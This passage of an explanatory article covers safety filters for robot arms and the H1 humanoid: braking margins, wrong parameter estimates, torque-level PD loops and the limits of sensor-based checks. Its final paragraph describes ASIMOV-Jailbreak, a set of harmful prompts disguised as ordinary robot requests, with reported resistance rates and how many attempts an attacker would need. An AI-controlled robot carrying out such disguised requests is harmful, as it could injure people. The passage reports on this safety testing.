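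Better design can prevent some of these cases. The margin d − v²/(2B) includes the braking limit from the start, and a shield checks that the backup still works before it allows an action. Stopping is usually a good fallback for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that stopped in the middle of a step would fall over. Even so, when the researchers commanded the H1 to walk aggressively fast, the filter kept it going longer by preventing violations that would have shut it down.

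The filter can also contain wrong numbers, just as a mill's tool table can contain a wrong entry. For example, if the hand picks up a heavy part, it might be able to brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared while the filter still uses 1. If the hand is half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at 1 metre a second, the filter calculates that it can just stop in time, but it hits the wall at 0.45 metres a second.

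An engineer can allow for this by always using 0.8, which lowers the highest safe speed at half a metre from 1 metre a second to 0.89. That is a small reduction if 0.8 is the worst case. Estimating the disturbance while the robot runs, as Muraccioli and colleagues do, reduces speed less, but the estimate lags behind the disturbance.

### A boundary instead of a path

The simplest barrier filter for an axis that takes speed commands is much like a mill's servo loop. The servo loop sets the speed to k times the distance from the commanded position, while the filter only limits the speed to λ times the distance from the wall. Because the filter sets only a limit, it doesn't make the axis follow a path, and a robot hand can put every bracket in the wrong container and still satisfy it.

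The H1 does have a loop of the mill's kind under its policy. The policy sends each joint a target angle, and a fixed rule turns it into a torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

But the policy's target angles aren't a program in the G-code sense, because the policy was trained with this loop in place and learned to output whatever targets produced useful torques. A target for the knee might lie 10 degrees beyond any angle the knee should reach, because the gap between the target and the actual angle makes the leg push hard enough to carry the robot's weight. A following error that large would be a fault on a mill's rotary axis, but it may be what keeps the robot upright. Muraccioli and colleagues therefore have their filter follow the torques instead of the target angles.

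A filter can enforce only limits that somebody can write as a formula and a sensor can measure. Joint angles qualify because every joint has an encoder and a manufacturer's limit. A wall qualifies if it stays where the map puts it. People are harder because something has to recognise them first. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the company's robot models can detect a person entering their working area and are designed to stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory can avoid having to recognise people by using a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the power when anything breaks one, but a passing trolley will also stop the robot.

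Some hazards depend on what an instruction means. Handing over a knife may be fine in a kitchen and a crime elsewhere, even if the arm moves the same way. For such cases developers rely on the model's training and count how often it works. Along with Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful prompts disguised as ordinary requests to a robot. 凤凰网科技 reports that another of the company's models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. If each new disguise had the same 0.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts.
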